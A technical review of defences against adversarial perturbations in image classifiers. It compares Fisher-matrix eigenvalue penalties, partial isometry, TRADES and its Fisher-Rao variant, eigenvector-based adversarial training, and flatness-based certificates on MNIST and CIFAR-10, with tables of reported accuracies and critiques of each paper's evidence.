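Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, work out how large the eigenvalues can be for a network to resist every perturbation up to length ε. They measure output changes by the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions when the Fisher matrix measures each small step. Let δ be this distance from the network's output to the nearest output with a different top class. If the matrix stayed the same along the way and every eigenvalue of G(x) were at most δ²/ε², no perturbation shorter than ε could change the class.

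Their penalty grows whenever any of the C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues differs from δ²/ε², so it also penalizes eigenvalues that are too small. A network can't avoid this penalty by scaling up its logits. The table applies both penalties to the two-class example, with ε = 1 and a margin of 1 in every row.

| Logits multiplied by | Cross-entropy | λmax | Shen and colleagues' Σ 1/p_i | Target δ²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
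| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.038 | 4.2 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0045 | 22,028 | 2.4 |

For the less confident network in the first row, λmax matches the target almost exactly, as expected for a margin of 1. For the more confident one, λmax is more than 500 times too small. The condition λmax ≤ δ²/ε² would then hold for any ε up to 23, although the boundary is at distance 1. Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge that their local condition gives no guarantee for a perturbation of a given size.

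They also replace δ with the distance to the uniform distribution, which is easier to compute. The two are equal when there are two classes. With ten classes and a fully confident network, the distance to the uniform distribution is 2.50 while δ is 1.57, which makes the target eigenvalue 2.5 times too large. Their nominal radius of 5.6 on MNIST therefore corresponds to a radius of about 3.5.

The method uses only ordinary images, so it comes closest to testing the eigenvalues alone. The table gives the accuracy of a small network on MNIST under AutoAttack and of a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. (The paper prints the two MNIST attack strengths the other way round, but a change of 1.5 per pixel would exceed the whole brightness range.)

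| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Euclidean length 1.5 | MNIST, 0.15 per pixel | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 35.7% | 10.4% | 92.9% | 0.5% |
| Penalty of Shen and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 90.0% | 4.1% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 99.0% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 86.2% | 3.7% |
| Partial isometry | 96.5% | 43.4% | 22.2% | 76.9% | 39.7% |
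| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 73.3% | 95.4% | 80.8% | 66.6% |

On MNIST, the penalty of Shen and colleagues made the network much easier to fool than an undefended one. Partial isometry made the network harder to fool, though it helped far less than adversarial training. Its results look better on CIFAR-10, but there Shi-Garrier and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate undefended network and then applied them to the defended one. This tests whether the two networks share weaknesses, and an attacker who can compute gradients on the defended network would probably fool it more often.

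They also found that partial isometry withstood larger perturbations than adversarial training on MNIST. Its accuracy dropped to 50% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4, compared with 0.325 for adversarial training. However, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move by 0.4 only if every step went in the same direction. The attack was therefore weak at the sizes where partial isometry did best.

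Such a penalty lowers accuracy when it is too strong. *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* compares networks trained without a related isometry penalty to networks trained with it at five strengths. Stronger penalties made the networks more resistant to a one-step gradient attack, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images went from 85% without the penalty to 87% at a strength of 0.01, 79% at 1 and 25% at 10.

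### Penalising the change itself

Another way around the loophole is to find a perturbed copy x′ of each image and penalise the change in the output between x and x′. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds a multiple of the KL divergence between the two outputs to the cross-entropy, with x′ chosen to maximise that divergence. For a very small Euclidean limit ε on the perturbation, the largest possible divergence is approximately ½ε²λmax, so TRADES would penalise the leading eigenvalue. At the limits used in practice, it penalises the change in output over the whole step. Scaling up the logits doesn't avoid this penalty, because a step that reaches the decision boundary still changes the output.

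Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, replace the KL divergence in this loss with the squared Fisher–Rao distance. For two softmax outputs p and q the distance is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ_c √(p_c q_c).

For small changes, ½d² and the KL divergence agree, so the two losses penalise the same matrix. They differ for large changes because d never exceeds π. If an attack changes a two-class logit difference from 10 to −10, the KL divergence is 10 and ½d² is 4.9. If it changes the difference from 20 to −20, the KL divergence is 20 and ½d² is still 4.9. The Fisher–Rao loss therefore puts less weight than the KL loss on images whose prediction the attack has completely overturned.

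They trained a large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, five times with each loss and attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255 per pixel.

| Dataset | TRADES, no attack | TRADES, attacked | Fisher–Rao, no attack | Fisher–Rao, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.84% | 50.47% | 85.98% | 51.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.62% | 25.89% | 61.03% | 26.42% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is about one percentage point, more than chance variation between runs would explain. But it depends on the TRADES setup. In a second comparison in the same paper, TRADES reached 52.12% accuracy under attack, more than the Fisher–Rao loss, and 84.79% on ordinary images. Picot and colleagues multiply d² by 12 and the KL divergence by 6, which makes their penalty four times as strong for small changes. They chose 12 so that the accuracy on ordinary images would match. They did not measure λmax, so the experiment compares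 two ways of penalising a large change in the output but does not show how either affects the spectrum.

### Training on steps along the eigenvector

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* provides the most direct test so far, reporting both the eigenvalues and the robustness of the trained networks. For each training image, the method computes the leading eigenvector of G(x) and shifts each pixel by 8/255 in the direction given by the sign of its entry. The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy on both the original and the perturbed image. Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass per class, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it needs about as much computation as a ten-step attack.

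The printed algorithm omits the loss check that Zhao and colleagues use to choose the eigenvector's direction. If the code omits it too, some of the perturbed images are easier to classify than the originals.

The paper also introduces a variant that follows gradients instead of eigenvectors. It takes several steps that increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence, then trains on the result. The table compares both methods with four others for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper uses the MIFGSM and PIFGSM attacks to generate training images.

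| Training method | Median λmax | Images with λmax ≤ 0.01 | No attack | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.301 | 24.4% | 80.72% | 64.93% | 48.74% |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 26.8% | 81.92% | 64.11% | 50.98% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 34.0% | 78.87% | 62.37% | 46.20% |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 33.1% | 82.61% | 64.22% | 48.37% |
| Cross-entropy plus KL | 0.113 | 32.6% | 81.90% | 70.15% | 60.33% |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.029 | 45.0% | 82.69% | 70.47% | 55.25% |

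The eigenvector method has the smallest median eigenvalue and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, and the paper presents the low eigenvalues as support for its geometric argument. The other results in the table don't fit that interpretation well. TRADES has twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training but is 2.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Among the four methods from earlier work, the one with the largest eigenvalue is the most robust.

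The comparison between the two new methods is the most informative. Their eigenvalues differ by a factor of four, but their AutoAttack accuracies differ by only 0.32 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on 10,000 test images (about 0.46 points). AutoAttack fools 14.35% of the images that the gradient variant classifies correctly, against 14.78% for the other method. Under C&W, the gradient variant leads by five points.

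Differences in the networks' confidence could explain much of the difference in eigenvalues. TRADES penalises changes in the output, which discourages extreme probabilities, and less extreme probabilities raise Q(p). Comparing all six networks at the same temperature would be cleaner. Single-step training could also have flattened the output at the training images but not farther from them, though AutoAttack's gradient-free attack partly guards against this.

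On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the gradient variant overtakes the eigenvector method, with 24.30% accuracy against 23.20% under AutoAttack for ResNet-18. The paper suggests that the network underfits the data, that a single step is less reliable than several, and that so many classes make the estimate of G(x) noisy. The first two explanations seem more likely than the third, because the algorithm sums over all the classes and so computes G(x) exactly, apart from rounding.

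### What the scores mean on a public scale

The six networks were trained on images perturbed by at most 8/255 per pixel, while AutoAttack tested them with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.5. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 input values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 3.5 times the test limit, but a perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single value by far more than 8/255.

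RobustBench keeps separate rankings for Euclidean and per-pixel limits and uses AutoAttack for both. Several of the leading entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 per pixel score between 70% and 72%. The eigenvector method's 70.47% isn't comparable with these scores because it was measured under a Euclidean limit. PGD training and TRADES give an idea of the gap between the two tests. They score 62% and 65% in the table above, but Picot and colleagues measured 44% and 50 to 52% with a much larger network and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. A fair ranking of the eigenvector method would use the Euclidean list, and preferably a network trained with Euclidean perturbations as well.

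The Fisher–Rao loss belongs on the per-pixel list. It reached 59.97% with 500,000 extra training images. Picot and colleagues took those images and the training schedule from Carmon and colleagues, whose RobustBench entry scores 59.53%. Some of the leaders score about 71% using larger networks and 50 million synthetic images. Changes in data and network size have evidently affected these scores much more than the choice between two penalties on the output distribution.

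### Flatter weights

The inequality between the first-layer weights and the input suggests a different intervention, training the network to have a flatter loss in weight space. This should also make the network less sensitive to its input, unless the first-layer weights grow.

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains directly for flatness. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill along the loss gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Near a minimum, the worst change of length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ²λmax, where λmax is now the leading eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, so the method favours weights for which this eigenvalue is small. As explained earlier, λmax of F does not limit input sensitivity, because F averages over images. The method comes closer to what the inequality requires if it takes the uphill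 step separately for each image or small group of images.

Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the images first, as in adversarial training, and then the weights. It can improve robustness, but this does not show that flatness alone would have done so. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* reports that one such method, GAWP, reached 68.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That is within 1.6 points of the eigenvector method, although GAWP computes no eigenvectors of G(x).

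In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) study flatness in another sense, as how much the loss on adversarial examples changes when the weights change. They focus on robust overfitting, in which this loss keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on new ones. Flatness in this sense relates to whether the robustness a network has already learned carries over to new images.

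*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) reports that when adversarial training is distributed across several computers, the flatness of the resulting network depends on how the computers exchange their results. When attacks were limited to small perturbations, the decentralised schemes gave flatter networks than the centralised one. This result prompted the paper's question of whether flatter networks are always more robust.

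### Flat, confident and wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, answer that flatness gives local robustness only. Their measure is relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of the loss by the size of the weights so that rescaling a layer matters less. For the last layer and a single image it has a simple form. If h is the activation vector that enters the last layer and W is that layer's weight matrix, then

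relative flatness = ‖h‖² tr(WᵀQ(p)W).

A small value means the loss is flat. The matrix WᵀQ(p)W is the hidden-layer Fisher matrix at h, so this measure of the weights also measures sensitivity to the activations. It therefore gives information about nearby perturbations, and saturation affects it too.

Suppose an attack changes an image so that a two-class network's logit difference goes from 10 to −10 while ‖h‖ stays about the same. The factor p₁p₂ starts at 0.000045, rises to 0.25 at the decision boundary and falls back to 0.000045. The loss is flat at the original image and about equally flat at the final one, where the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99995. Walter and colleagues find that adversarial examples often lie in such large, flat regions.

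They also turned a bound based on relative flatness into a certificate, a radius within which the loss supposedly cannot rise by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the certificate is invalid. The KL divergence has no term linear in the perturbation, but the loss for a given label does. At a minimum of the training loss, these linear terms average to zero across images, but individual images still have them.

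Opazo's counterexample has two classes, one input and three training examples. All three examples have x = 1 and two belong to the second class, so the best the network can do is give that class a probability of 2/3. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for the second class by 0.0023, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate's formula allows.

The omission matters in real networks too. Opazo perturbed the last hidden layer of five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images, using steps of a thousandth of the activation's length. The loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the omitted linear term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Opazo derives a corrected bound that includes both terms, and it held in all 71,680 measurements. The bound is nearly exact for tiny steps but typically 38 times too high for steps of a hundredth of the activation's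 length.

The other flaw Opazo identifies affects training. In practice, researchers replace tr(WᵀQ(p)W) with the upper bound ‖W‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Adding the same vector to every class's row of W leaves all predictions unchanged but can make this bound arbitrarily large. When Opazo used the bound as a penalty, two networks that computed the same function moved in different directions after one training step. Opazo fixes this by first subtracting the average row from W. Without this correction, an experiment that lowers the penalty and finds a change in robustness may not have changed flatness.

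### Separating the eigenvalue from the perturbed examples

Adversarial training changes λmax and also teaches the network the correct labels for perturbed images. To separate these effects, one can train four versions of a network, with and without perturbed images and with and without an eigenvalue penalty. Comparing the two networks trained without perturbed images isolates the effect of the penalty, and comparing the other two shows what the penalty adds to adversarial training.

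Shi-Garrier and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of their penalty and adversarial training on MNIST. Under perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5, accuracy was 35.7% with neither, 43.4% with the penalty alone and 73.3% with adversarial training alone. They left using both to future work. Their penalty raises small eigenvalues as well as lowering large ones, so the results do not isolate the effect of a lower λmax. A penalty on the leading eigenvalue at a fixed temperature would test that effect more directly. Training at several penalty strengths, as in the study of isometric representations, would show whether robustness improves steadily as the eigenvalue falls.

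The eigenvector method of *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* needs a different control, because it has no penalty to switch off. The control would replace the leading eigenvector with the loss gradient, the second eigenvector or a random direction, and keep the step size and everything else the same. The paper's ablation varies only the loss of the gradient variant. If the loss gradient gave the same robustness with a larger λmax, the benefit would come from training on perturbed images, not from a smaller λmax.

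The corresponding comparison for weights is between sharpness-aware minimisation on ordinary images, adversarial training, and the two combined. It would need a measure of flatness that does not change when the layers are rescaled. It would also need to measure the size of the first-layer weights, which determines how much flatness can limit the input gradients.
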